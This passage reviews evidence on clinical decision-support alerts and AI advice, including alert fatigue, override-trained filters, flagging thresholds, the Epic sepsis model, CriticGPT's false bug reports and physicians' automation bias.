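The researchers may not have measured all of the benefit. Avoiding a needless antibiotic may mainly benefit other patients, by limiting resistance. Treating anaemia or high blood pressure may take months or years to benefit the patient.

Patients may also react badly to a good decision. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues think the difference reflects whether patients felt they had got the medicine they needed. A mother who leaves without an antibiotic may go to a pharmacy for one, and researchers who treat outside visits as a sign of poor care would count her visit against the doctor.

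The trial's setting may also have reduced the difference between the two groups. The trial began four days after the 2025 rollout ended, in the same network of clinics, so some clinicians in the control group may already have used AI Consult and learned from it. Clinicians in both groups worked in the same buildings and could exchange ideas. Penda's regular audits and feedback had probably left less room for improvement than at an ordinary clinic.

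A less favourable explanation is that the notes improved more than the care. Clinicians with the tool could copy its suggestions into the record, making a treatment plan look better to a reviewer even if the patient's treatment was much the same.

The visits where a flag could matter most are very rare. During the 2025 rollout, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate died after seeing a clinician without the tool. The software, running silently, had produced several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs. In the group with the tool, an infant with low oxygen died after AI Consult had recommended oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw those alerts, which were not reliably visible at that stage. Both studies were far too small to measure how often heeding such an alert saves a life.

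Few other trials have tested language models that check clinicians' decisions. Agweyu and colleagues cite two other randomised trials from 2026, but both tested chatbots, one for primary care and one that helps patients move from primary care to a specialist. The best models are now far ahead of GPT-4o and should give better advice. Better advice would not by itself solve the problem in the Kenyan trial, where clinicians fully followed only a fifth of red alerts, although most of the alerts were already sound.

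### Pharmacists working with a language model

In hospitals, pharmacists often review prescriptions before patients receive the drugs. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model helped them find errors. The researchers wrote 40 complex patient cases containing 91 prescribing errors, which they adapted from real reports at a Singapore hospital. Six pharmacists each reviewed one set of cases alone and another with advice from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. They had an hour and a half for every seven or eight cases.

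With the model, the pharmacists correctly identified 61% of the errors, compared with 46% without it. The model helped most with errors that could cause serious harm, where accuracy was about one and a half times as high with the model as without it. The pharmacists and the model together caught 66% of these errors, while the model alone caught 52%. False alarms also made up a smaller share of the pharmacists' reports, as 57% of the problems they reported with the model were real, compared with 52% without it.

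The overall difference between pharmacists with the model, pharmacists alone and the model alone was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), which is unsurprising with only six pharmacists. The study is therefore promising but weak evidence.

The model seems to have made the pharmacists worse at identifying one type of error. They identified 52% of wrong doses alone but only 43% with its help. Ong and colleagues point out that dosing rules vary between hospitals and countries and that the model was trained on general text. A pharmacist who trusted its output about a dose could have dismissed a correct suspicion. Advice can therefore cause mistakes even when the person makes the final decision, and an average improvement can hide a type of decision that people would make better without help.

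### Warnings that failed or did harm

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested a warning that was almost always accurate. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that often causes no symptoms, and doctors frequently miss it. Software detected it from blood tests in 6,030 patients at six American hospitals. For a random half of these patients, clinicians who opened the patient's record saw a pop-up warning with a link to a list of suitable tests.

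Clinicians noticed the alerts. They recorded the kidney injury for 70% of patients with an alert and 63% of those without one, and ordered a fluid drip for 38% and 35% respectively. But within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with an alert had got worse, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% of those without one.

At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with an alert died within 14 days, compared with 8.6% of those without one and 8.6% before the trial. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. But Wilson and colleagues grouped the hospitals this way only after the trial, and at the four teaching hospitals slightly fewer patients died with the alert. They treat the finding as a reason for further research, not as proof that the alert caused the extra deaths.

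Wilson and colleagues could not find what caused the deaths. Extra fluids, changes in drugs and the number of other alerts did not explain them. They suggest that the pop-ups may have distracted clinicians from more important care or pushed them to act when nothing was needed. The hospitals had enrolled patients without consent, on the assumption that a purely informational alert carried minimal risk. Wilson and colleagues later wrote that this assumption had proved incorrect.

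The alert gave clinicians a fact about the patient but didn't identify a decision as a mistake or recommend a change. A later trial with more than 5,000 patients tested a narrower alert, for patients with a kidney injury who were taking drugs that could make it worse. *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler, 2022) reports that clinicians stopped more of those drugs and that one subgroup of patients did better. A benefit in one subgroup is weak evidence, but comparing the two alerts suggests that alerts work better when clinicians can act on them directly.

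Hospitals can make warnings harder for clinicians to ignore. Starting in August 2006, researchers at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia tested a "nearly hard stop" on orders combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can make warfarin dangerously strong. The computer blocked the order, and clinicians who still wanted it had to take extra steps, usually calling the pharmacy.

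The hard-stop alerts were very effective at changing clinicians' behaviour. Clinicians gave up the order after 57% of 194 alerts, compared with 14% of 148 cases under the usual practice. But Penn Medicine reports that the university's review board halted the trial after six months because four patients who needed one of the drugs had received it late. None of the four came to harm.

A hard stop is closer to a correction than to a flag, because the patient goes without the drug if the doctor does nothing further. The hard stop led clinicians to drop about 85 more orders than they would have under usual practice, but it also caused four known delays. This might be worthwhile if several of those 85 patients would otherwise have had a serious bleed, but the trial was too small and ended too early to show how many would have.

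## Alert fatigue and its causes

In the Kenyan trial, clinicians fully followed only a fifth of the red alerts, although most of the alerts were sound. A common explanation for results like this is alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to warnings because they receive too many, or too many useless ones. *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, 2009) describes an early case at a Rotterdam hospital, where doctors complained that the new prescribing software produced too many useless alerts and admitted that they often confirmed orders without reading them.

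### How often clinicians override drug alerts

Researchers often write that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug alerts. The range comes from *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), a review of 17 papers, nine of which gave figures. Both ends come from Boston, where the override rate for one kind of allergy alert at a teaching hospital rose from 49% to 73% over five years, and primary care doctors overrode 96% of alerts about medium-severity drug interactions. The range leaves out one hospital mentioned in the review, where doctors overrode only 27% of the most serious overdose warnings.

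The 49% and 96% therefore describe two kinds of alert more than twenty years ago, but newer override rates are similar or higher. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found override rates from 46% to 96% across 23 studies. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports that clinicians at a large hospital in Alabama overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug allergy alerts in 2023.

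### Overload or desensitisation

Alert fatigue could arise from cognitive overload or desensitisation. In cognitive overload, clinicians receive more information than they have time to sort, and useless alerts make the sorting harder. In desensitisation, an alert gradually loses its effect as clinicians get used to it. Reducing the number of alerts could help with overload, and retiring old alerts or changing how they look could help with desensitisation.

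*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards et al., 2017) tested both explanations on the records of 112 primary care clinicians at health centres in and around New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders for recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

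The researchers had no direct measure of overload, so they estimated the amount of work from each clinician's number of patients and visits, and its complexity from the number of alerts per visit and the patients' other illnesses. They could not judge a million alerts by hand, so they treated an alert as probably uninformative if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year. For a typical clinician, about a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were such repeats.

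The amount of work made no difference to how often clinicians accepted reminders. But clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, about 30% less for each additional reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. These are relative reductions, from a median acceptance rate of about 19%.

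A 30% fall in the acceptance rate with each additional reminder is large enough that adding one could reduce the total number clinicians act on. For example, a clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them would act on an average of 0.6 per visit. With a fourth reminder, the rate would fall to 14% and the average to 0.56.

| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Accepted per 100 visits |
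|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 57 |
| 3 | 20% | 60 |
| 4 | 14% | 56 |
| 5 | 10% | 49 |

Clinicians who get four or more reminders act on fewer in total than those who get three. If this is right, a useless alert does more harm than wasting the seconds needed to dismiss it, which affects how sure a system should be before it flags. But the study compared different clinicians and did not add reminders to anyone's visits, so other differences between clinicians may explain part of the pattern. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit also accepted more reminders, the opposite of what overload would cause. The researchers suggest this may be because their patients took more drugs.

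The results for drug alerts were less clear because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, leaving little room for the rate to fall. Repeats appeared to reduce acceptance about as much as they did for reminders, but after the researchers adjusted for other factors, this could have been due to chance. The number of drug alerts per visit had no clear effect. Nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert, though the rates were only 0.9% and 0.2%.

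To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders for at least six months each. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, probably because patients seen late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere.

The study therefore supports overload as an explanation, especially overload from many alerts in one visit and from repeated alerts. Its evidence against desensitisation is weaker, because it covers only six reminders, none of them a drug alert. The clinicians typically received thousands of alerts a year, so they may have stopped paying attention to alerts before the new ones appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

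### What an override can mean

A high override rate can mean that clinicians are ignoring good advice, but it can also mean that most of the alerts are wrong. Suppose two clinics each receive 100 alerts, and the doctors at both override 90. At the first clinic, only ten alerts are sound and the doctors accept exactly those, so the problem is the software. At the second, 50 are sound, but the doctors accept ten at random, five sound and five false. They miss the other 45 sound alerts because they aren't paying enough attention.

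Software is at least part of the problem at the Alabama hospital. Only 9.7% of its allergy alerts were for the same drug recorded as the patient's allergy. The rest were for related drugs, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded reaction to morphine. In 70% of alerts, the patient had already received the ordered drug, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues think the software might safely omit 52% to 70% of its alerts.

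However, the same records are consistent with clinicians overriding alerts out of habit. They overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others, so the danger hardly affected their response. The reasons they gave do little to explain the overrides. The most common was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", but doctors told the researchers that they often expect an alert to be false and select a meaningless reason, such as the default.

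Other researchers have asked experts to judge from patients' records whether each override was appropriate. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29% to 100%. The share was usually high for allergy alerts, at 63% or more, but ranged from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. Earlier studies in the 2006 review found that adverse events followed 2.3% to 6% of overridden alerts. In the two studies that also judged whether these events were preventable, preventable events followed 0.8% and 0% of overrides.

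An appropriate override doesn't rule out fatigue either. A doctor who dismisses every alert without reading it will be right whenever the alert is false, and reviewers who see only the record will count those overrides as appropriate.

### How junior doctors describe it

Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors from ten Australian hospitals for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026). The doctors described three problems. Sometimes they did not notice an alert. Sometimes they recognised it from its title or colour and dismissed it without reading the rest, which one doctor compared to playing "whack-a-mole". Sometimes they read it, but working out what it meant and what to do took too much effort.

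The doctors complained most about alerts that took effort to deal with, and some eventually began dismissing these automatically to avoid the work. Many were not tired by the alerts they dismissed at a glance, and thought they could recognise them reliably. Some of these alerts were even useful as quick prompts. Newton and colleagues conclude that override rates and response times are not enough to measure fatigue, since a fast dismissal may come from skill or inattention, and a slow one from careful thought or confusion.

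The study had no data on what the doctors did, so it can't show whether their quick dismissals were as reliable as they believed. When alerts look similar, a doctor who expects a minor interaction may click past a serious allergy. Some participants had seen patients prescribed drugs they were allergic to.

The interviews also suggest causes that Ancker and colleagues could not measure. Junior doctors were influenced by their colleagues, some of whom clicked through alerts with visible annoyance. They gave less priority to alerts sent to a whole team, because no one in particular was responsible for them, but welcomed alerts about discharge medicines, for which they felt personally responsible. Alerts also competed with pagers, phone calls and messages for their attention. The total number of alerts bothered them mainly when they were repetitive, irrelevant or came all at once, which fits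 the results from New York. But several also described becoming desensitised, so the two mechanisms probably operate together.

### Fewer, graded and quieter alerts

Clinicians disagree about which alerts are useless, which makes it hard to choose which ones to turn off. Van der Sijs took 24 interaction alerts that doctors at the Rotterdam hospital often overrode, and asked 18 doctors and six pharmacists whether the hospital could safely turn each one off. No alert had unanimous support for being turned off, and only three had the support of at least half. Many doctors said they could not decide for colleagues in other specialties. Specialists in internal medicine did agree on four alerts to turn off for themselves, which would have reduced the number they overrode by about 19%.

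A trial in Dutch intensive care units supports tailoring drug interaction alerts to one kind of ward. *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (Bakker, Klopotowska and Dongelmans, 2024) describes how units switched, at different times and in random order, to showing doctors only the interaction alerts that were highly relevant to intensive care. According to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, the trial included 9,887 patients, and the change reduced the number of high-risk drug combinations they received by 12% to 14%. Patients who did receive such a combination were more likely to be monitored properly. This is the best evidence that showing fewer alerts can improve care, and the gain came from choosing alerts by their relevance to the patients, not by how often doctors had dismissed them.

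Grading alerts by severity, as AI Consult does with its colours, has had mixed results. In one study in the 2006 review, doctors overrode 27% of serious overdose warnings and 53% of milder ones, but in another they overrode 89% of high-level interaction alerts and 85% of low-level ones. When van der Sijs added severity levels to the text of alerts, doctors were better informed but overrode more alerts. That might be good if the extra overrides were of minor alerts. One of the Australian doctors judged an alert's importance by how easy it was to close: "if it was so important, you couldn't click x, right?"

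Hospitals can also display less urgent alerts passively, as an icon or a coloured flag that doesn't interrupt. This saves time, but most of the alerts that the Australian doctors failed to notice were of this kind. Passive display therefore suits information that doctors know they need and will look for, but it is a poor choice for flagging mistakes they don't suspect.

### Filters that learn from overrides

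A more recent idea is to let software learn which alerts clinicians dismiss and stop showing them. Developers train the filter on past alerts and the clinicians' responses, much as they would train a model to copy prescriptions. The filter then hides an alert if

P(clinician overrides the alert | alert, patient) > threshold

The alerts still come from rules about good prescribing, but the filter copies clinicians when it decides which ones to show.

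The case for filtering alerts is that overrides contain useful information. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* reports that only 7.3% of 382 alerts were clinically relevant, in a review of 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. An alert that nobody reads also does no good, and removing it may leave doctors more attention for the others.

*The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) found ten studies, published by May 2023, of AI methods for improving hospital drug alerts. Only two of these trained a model to predict how clinicians would respond. The larger study used about 3.5 million alerts from an American university medical centre. Its best model could hide 54% of all alerts when set to keep at least 99% of those that clinicians had acted on.

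The 99% covers only alerts that clinicians heeded, so it does not measure how many of the hidden alerts they had been wrong to ignore. Comparing two American studies of outpatient prescribing suggests this number could be large. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers warnings about drugs that can be unsafe for patients with poor kidney function, and *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers interaction alerts. Reviewers checked 289 overrides in the first study and 496 in the second. The last row of the table multiplies the two rows above it.

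| | Kidney alerts | Interaction alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts overridden | 78% | 60% |
| Reviewed overrides judged inappropriate | 71% | 32% |
| Estimated share of all alerts wrongly overridden | 55% | 19% |

The estimates are rough because the reviewers saw only a sample of overrides, and the second study's sample came from the doctors with the highest override rates. Still, a filter trained on overrides would tend to hide the kidney alerts first, although doctors were much more often wrong to ignore them. If it hid every type of alert with an override rate above 75%, it would hide all the kidney alerts, including the 22% that doctors had been accepting.

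Such a filter also learns most from the clinicians who generate the most alerts. In the kidney study, 40 of the 584 prescribers triggered almost half of the alerts and overrode 90.5% of them, while the other prescribers overrode 70% on average. A filter trained on everyone's responses would therefore hide alerts from the more attentive prescribers partly because those 40 had overridden so many, unless it accounted for who was prescribing.

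Habitual overrides make the training data less reliable. In New York, when a clinician overrode a drug alert and it appeared again for the same patient that year, the clinician overrode it again 99.9% of the time. A filter trained on this data would treat each override as a separate decision, though they may all follow from one hurried click. Once the filter hides an alert, clinicians can no longer respond to it, so the developers get no new evidence that the filter was wrong. They could get some by still showing a small random sample of the alerts the filter would otherwise hide.

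Graafsma and colleagues found two systems in use at hospitals, and both look for prescribing errors. Neither of the two models that predicted responses was in use. One of the systems in use is MedAware, which compares orders with usual practice. The other served children's outpatient clinics at a Korean university hospital, where it reduced alerts from 1,613 to 158 a month. Its developers trained it on about 138,000 normal prescriptions and 1,609 errors, and it detected 81% of errors in their tests. No study in the review tested its model outside the hospitals that supplied its data.

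In *Beyond Human Error*, a review of drug safety in intensive care, Yun and van Zundert (2026) write that models trained on past responses can accurately suppress "low-value warnings". These models predict whether a clinician will dismiss a warning, which is different from predicting the warning's value. Yun and van Zundert acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulations, and call for trials to show that filtered alerts are as safe as unfiltered ones.

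Even a successful trial of that kind would show only that filtering is no worse than current practice. If doctors already ignore nearly all kidney alerts, hiding them will make little difference to patients, and the filter will pass the trial. But current practice may include many mistakes that a better alert could prevent.

### Training on expert review or patient outcomes

Developers could instead train a filter on experts' judgements of whether each alert was sound. This filter would keep most of the kidney alerts, because reviewers considered most overrides of them inappropriate. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the experts usually agreed closely. But each judgement requires someone to read the patient's record, so these studies cover hundreds of alerts, not millions. Experts can also agree on a mistake if they all learned the same outdated rule.

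One study in the review by Graafsma and colleagues used past recommendations about antimicrobial prescriptions to learn new rules for a hospital's alerts. The learned rules found 31% of the prescriptions that reviewers confirmed as inappropriate, while the existing written rules found 94%. But the learned rules caught five that the written rules had missed, so they were more useful as an addition than as a replacement.

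Patient outcomes could expose a mistake that doctors and reviewers share. The quantity to estimate would be

benefit of an alert = P(harm | alert hidden) − P(harm | alert shown)

Ranking alerts by the harm they prevent can give very different results from ranking them by override rate. Suppose doctors dismiss 950 of 1,000 alerts of one type, but each of the 50 they heed has a 20% chance of preventing an injury. Those alerts prevent ten injuries on average. If doctors dismiss only 500 of 1,000 alerts of another type, but each one they heed has a 1% chance of preventing an injury, those alerts prevent five. A filter trained on overrides would hide the first type, while one trained on outcomes would keep it.

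Ordinary records don't provide both halves of the formula. When a doctor heeds a warning and the patient stays well, nobody knows what would have happened if the doctor had ignored it, so a simple model could classify the warning as unnecessary. A hospital could find out by showing an alert for a random half of patients, as in the American trial of kidney injury alerts. But preventable harm after an override is rare, so such a trial would need a very large number of patients, and the hospital would have to justify withholding a warning it believed to be sound.

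Expert review is therefore the more practical starting point, with outcomes as a check on the most common alerts. Unlike override data, it also helps the hospital decide what to do about an alert. If reviewers find that an alert is usually wrong, the hospital can turn it off. If it is usually right but doctors dismiss it anyway, the hospital can shorten the message, show it at a better moment or send it to a pharmacist.

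## How sure a system should be before it flags

A hospital that knows how often a flag is correct still has to decide whether that is often enough. Even accurate software raises mostly false flags if the mistake it looks for is rare, but flagging it can still be worthwhile if the mistake is serious.

### Why most flags can be false

Suppose clinicians make 1,000 decisions and 5% of them are mistakes. A system catches 90% of the mistakes but also flags 10% of the sound decisions. It raises 45 true flags (90% of 50) and 95 false ones (10% of 950), so about two flags in three are false.

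The table shows what happens to the same system when mistakes are rarer or more common.

| Share of decisions that are mistakes | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |

The Kenyan clinics that used AI Consult were close to the last row, since about half of their treatment plans contained an error. This may partly explain why reviewers approved of most of AI Consult's red alerts. In a hospital where clinicians made fewer mistakes, a larger share of the software's alerts would probably be false.

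When mistakes are rare, catching more of them does little to raise the share of flags that are true. In the 5% case, a system that caught all 50 mistakes would still raise 95 false flags, and only 34% of its flags would be true. If it instead flagged only 2% of sound decisions, it would raise 19 false flags, and 70% of its flags would be true.

### When a flag is worth raising

Whether a flag is worth raising depends on six quantities:

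- p, the chance that the decision is a mistake
- h, the chance that the person heeds a true flag
- B, the gain if they do
- w, the chance that a false flag misleads the person into giving up a sound decision
- L, the loss if it does
- C, the cost of the interruption

On average,

benefit of a flag = p × h × B − (1 − p) × w × L − C

The flag pays when this is above zero. Collecting the terms that contain p gives a threshold:

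p > (C + wL) ÷ (hB + wL)

Suppose, for illustration, that an interruption does 1 unit of harm, correcting a mistake brings 20 units of benefit, and abandoning a sound decision does 10 units of harm. People correct their mistake after half of the true flags and abandon a sound decision after a tenth of the false ones. The threshold is then (1 + 1) ÷ (10 + 1), or about 0.18, so the system should flag any decision with at least about an 18% chance of being a mistake.

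If alert fatigue halves h to 0.25, the threshold rises to 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33, and the system in the 5% example is no longer worth using. Its 140 flags are as accurate as before, but they produce a net loss of 10 when people heed a quarter of the true ones, compared with a net benefit of 215 when people heed half.

A more serious mistake lowers the threshold. If correcting it gains 100 instead of 20, the system should flag at a probability of about 4%, accepting roughly 24 false flags for every true one. A quieter display also lowers the threshold by reducing C, but only if people still notice it. C also includes the attention that an extra alert takes away from other alerts.

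The threshold applies to each flag separately, so a good average can hide bad flags. This is where calibration matters, meaning the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. Suppose that in 60 of the 140 flagged decisions the model puts the chance of a mistake at 30%, but the true chance is 10%. The model flags all 60 because 0.30 is above the threshold. Each of these flags costs 0.9 on balance:

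0.1 × 0.5 × 20 − 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 − 1 = −0.9

Without those 60 flags, the total benefit would be 269 instead of 215. The hospital would not discover this from the overall share of true flags, which is 32%, well above the threshold. Underconfidence also reduces the benefit. If the model gives a decision a 10% chance of being a mistake when the real chance is 40%, it does not flag the decision, and the hospital loses a benefit of 2.4.

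Real values are much harder to get. A hospital can estimate p by having experts review a sample of decisions, but h and w depend on the people who receive the flags, and someone has to judge how bad each outcome is to set B and L.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose patient-record software many American hospitals use, released a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

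*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and flagged 18% of all patients, as Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) recount in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. In 1,000 hospital stays, that is about 23 true alerts, 157 false alerts and 47 missed cases.

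Changing the alert threshold would not have solved the problem, because the model was poor at distinguishing patients who developed sepsis from those who did not. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, which means it would score a randomly chosen patient from the first group above one from the second 63% of the time, while chance would give 50%. A lower threshold would have caught more cases but produced many more false alerts.

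Epic had reported much better results. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, a definition the researchers considered imprecise and of little clinical use.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that hospitals can adjust to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the first version at every site. At thresholds that caught 60% of each site's sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis, depending on the site, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version.

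The score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a threshold that suits one hospital may be badly wrong at another. A higher rate of sepsis also doesn't guarantee a larger share of correct alerts. Among the patients in the analysis, sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan as at MetroHealth in Cleveland, but a smaller share of Michigan's flagged patients developed it (13% against 20%). At the threshold used for this comparison, the model flagged 17% of Michigan's patients without sepsis and only 4% of MetroHealth's.

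These figures count each patient once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, counted both ways at three hospitals near Boston. They found 6 false alerts for every true one when counting patients, and 24 when counting predictions. Counting predictions is closer to what a nurse or doctor would experience if every high score produced an alert.

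Hospitals can mute further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this, and in their simulation it greatly reduced the number of alerts without making them more accurate. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, hardly better than chance. They think that patients who later develop sepsis often trigger an early false alert, which then mutes the correct one. Their hospitals used the general version of the model, so a version adjusted to local patients might do better.

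An alert also helps little if the doctor already suspects sepsis. The new model gives reasonably early warning. In the cases it caught, the typical alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics or a relevant test, depending on the site. But Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and cultures, so if an alert prompted those orders, they could have made the alert look correct.

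Neither study measured whether the alerts saved lives. If a heeded alert is worth 100 interruptions, as in the example with the 4% threshold, the benefit would roughly equal the burden even with 24 false alerts for each true one, but not if clinicians stop reading the alerts. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first. Given the results at all four sites, those organisations have little reason to keep the first version.

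### CriticGPT and invented bugs

Code reviewers face a similar choice, because reporting every suspicion catches more bugs but also flags some that don't exist. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI handled this with its code-checking model, CriticGPT.

Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. They then rated critiques of the altered code, recording whether each critique caught the bug and whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints. OpenAI trained a reward model on their overall ratings and used it to train CriticGPT.

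CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. But it also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than they did.

To control this balance, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest

score = reward model's rating + bonus × number of passages criticised

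A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more invented ones. OpenAI could adjust this balance by changing the bonus, without retraining the model. The standard setting produced about four comments per critique, but McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which balance helps people most. To find out, they would need to know how often comments lead reviewers to fix real bugs, how often invented bugs lead reviewers to change correct code, and how much each outcome matters.

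People working with CriticGPT began with its comments and often deleted some. Their critiques were about as thorough as the model's own but contained fewer invented bugs, a combination the model could not reach alone at any setting. This is good evidence for leaving the decision with a person, although these reviewers had far more time than a doctor has in a three-minute consultation.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a human had rated flawless. People then reviewed answers it had criticised, with its critiques to help them, and 24% of these reviews found a flaw that substantially lowered the rating. Second reviewers who checked flawless-rated answers without a critique rated only 6% as similarly poor. Part of this difference probably comes from selection, since the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. About three-quarters of the flags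 did not lead to a much lower rating, but the exercise was still worthwhile because it exposed hundreds of errors that people had missed.

CriticGPT was a GPT-4 model working on short pieces of code, so we can't infer much about current systems from its error rates. A better model would catch more real bugs for each false one it reported, but its developers would still have to choose how confident it should be before reporting a bug.

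### When people follow wrong advice

The example threshold assumed that one false flag in ten misleads someone. Studies of physicians suggest that the real figure can be much higher.

In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six suggestions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that these physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received suggestions without these errors. Their leading diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

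The drop in the three altered cases was probably about twice as large as these averages suggest, because the other three suggestions were the same for both groups. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Nobody in the trial worked without AI, so the result combines two effects. Some physicians may have abandoned a correct diagnosis, while others may have been wrong anyway and only missed the help of good advice. Only those who abandoned a correct diagnosis count towards w.

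A Spanish simulation study did include physicians working without AI. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, with the AI's help randomly assigned to about half of the consultations. The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it.

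When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors who could not see it did so 38.8% of the time, because the cases were difficult and people and AI often made the same error. Attributing every agreement with wrong advice to the AI's influence would therefore greatly exaggerate that influence. The 17-point difference could be due to chance, and the researchers' listed affiliations include the company that makes the tool.

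*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring both h and w. In the study, 46 physicians each answered 16 questions about skin disease, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. This is much like receiving a flag after making a decision. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

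Physicians switched to the AI's answer 64% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, and gave up the right answer 35% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. Both rates depended heavily on whether the physician thought at least one of the sources supported the AI's answer.

| | A source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong physician accepted the AI's right answer (h) | 77% | 34% |
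| Right physician accepted the AI's wrong answer (w) | 65% | 8% |

A convincing source increased both the benefit of good advice and the harm from bad advice. With the costs from the earlier example, the threshold would be 0.34 for flags with a convincing source and 0.24 for those without, so flags with convincing sources would need stronger evidence of a mistake. Convincing sources would do more good than harm overall only when the chance of a mistake was above about 40%. These calculations are rough because the two values of w come from only 23 and 25 decisions. The study also did not randomly vary the sources, so wrong answers that seemed well supported may have been harder to reject for other reasons.

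A good record can make wrong advice more persuasive too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The researchers had actually written the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The study shows how people respond to supposed AI advice, but not how often a real product misleads them.

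Experience therefore helps but doesn't solve the problem. Warning people that the AI makes mistakes may also help, though perhaps not immediately. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which people classified grids of dark and light cells. On grids the AI got wrong, people using the AI misclassified 35% without a warning and 32% with one, while people without the AI misclassified 4%. In a second phase, the error rates on the same kind of grid were 24% without the warning and 15% with it, so the warning seems to have reduced how much of the AI's error people carried forward.

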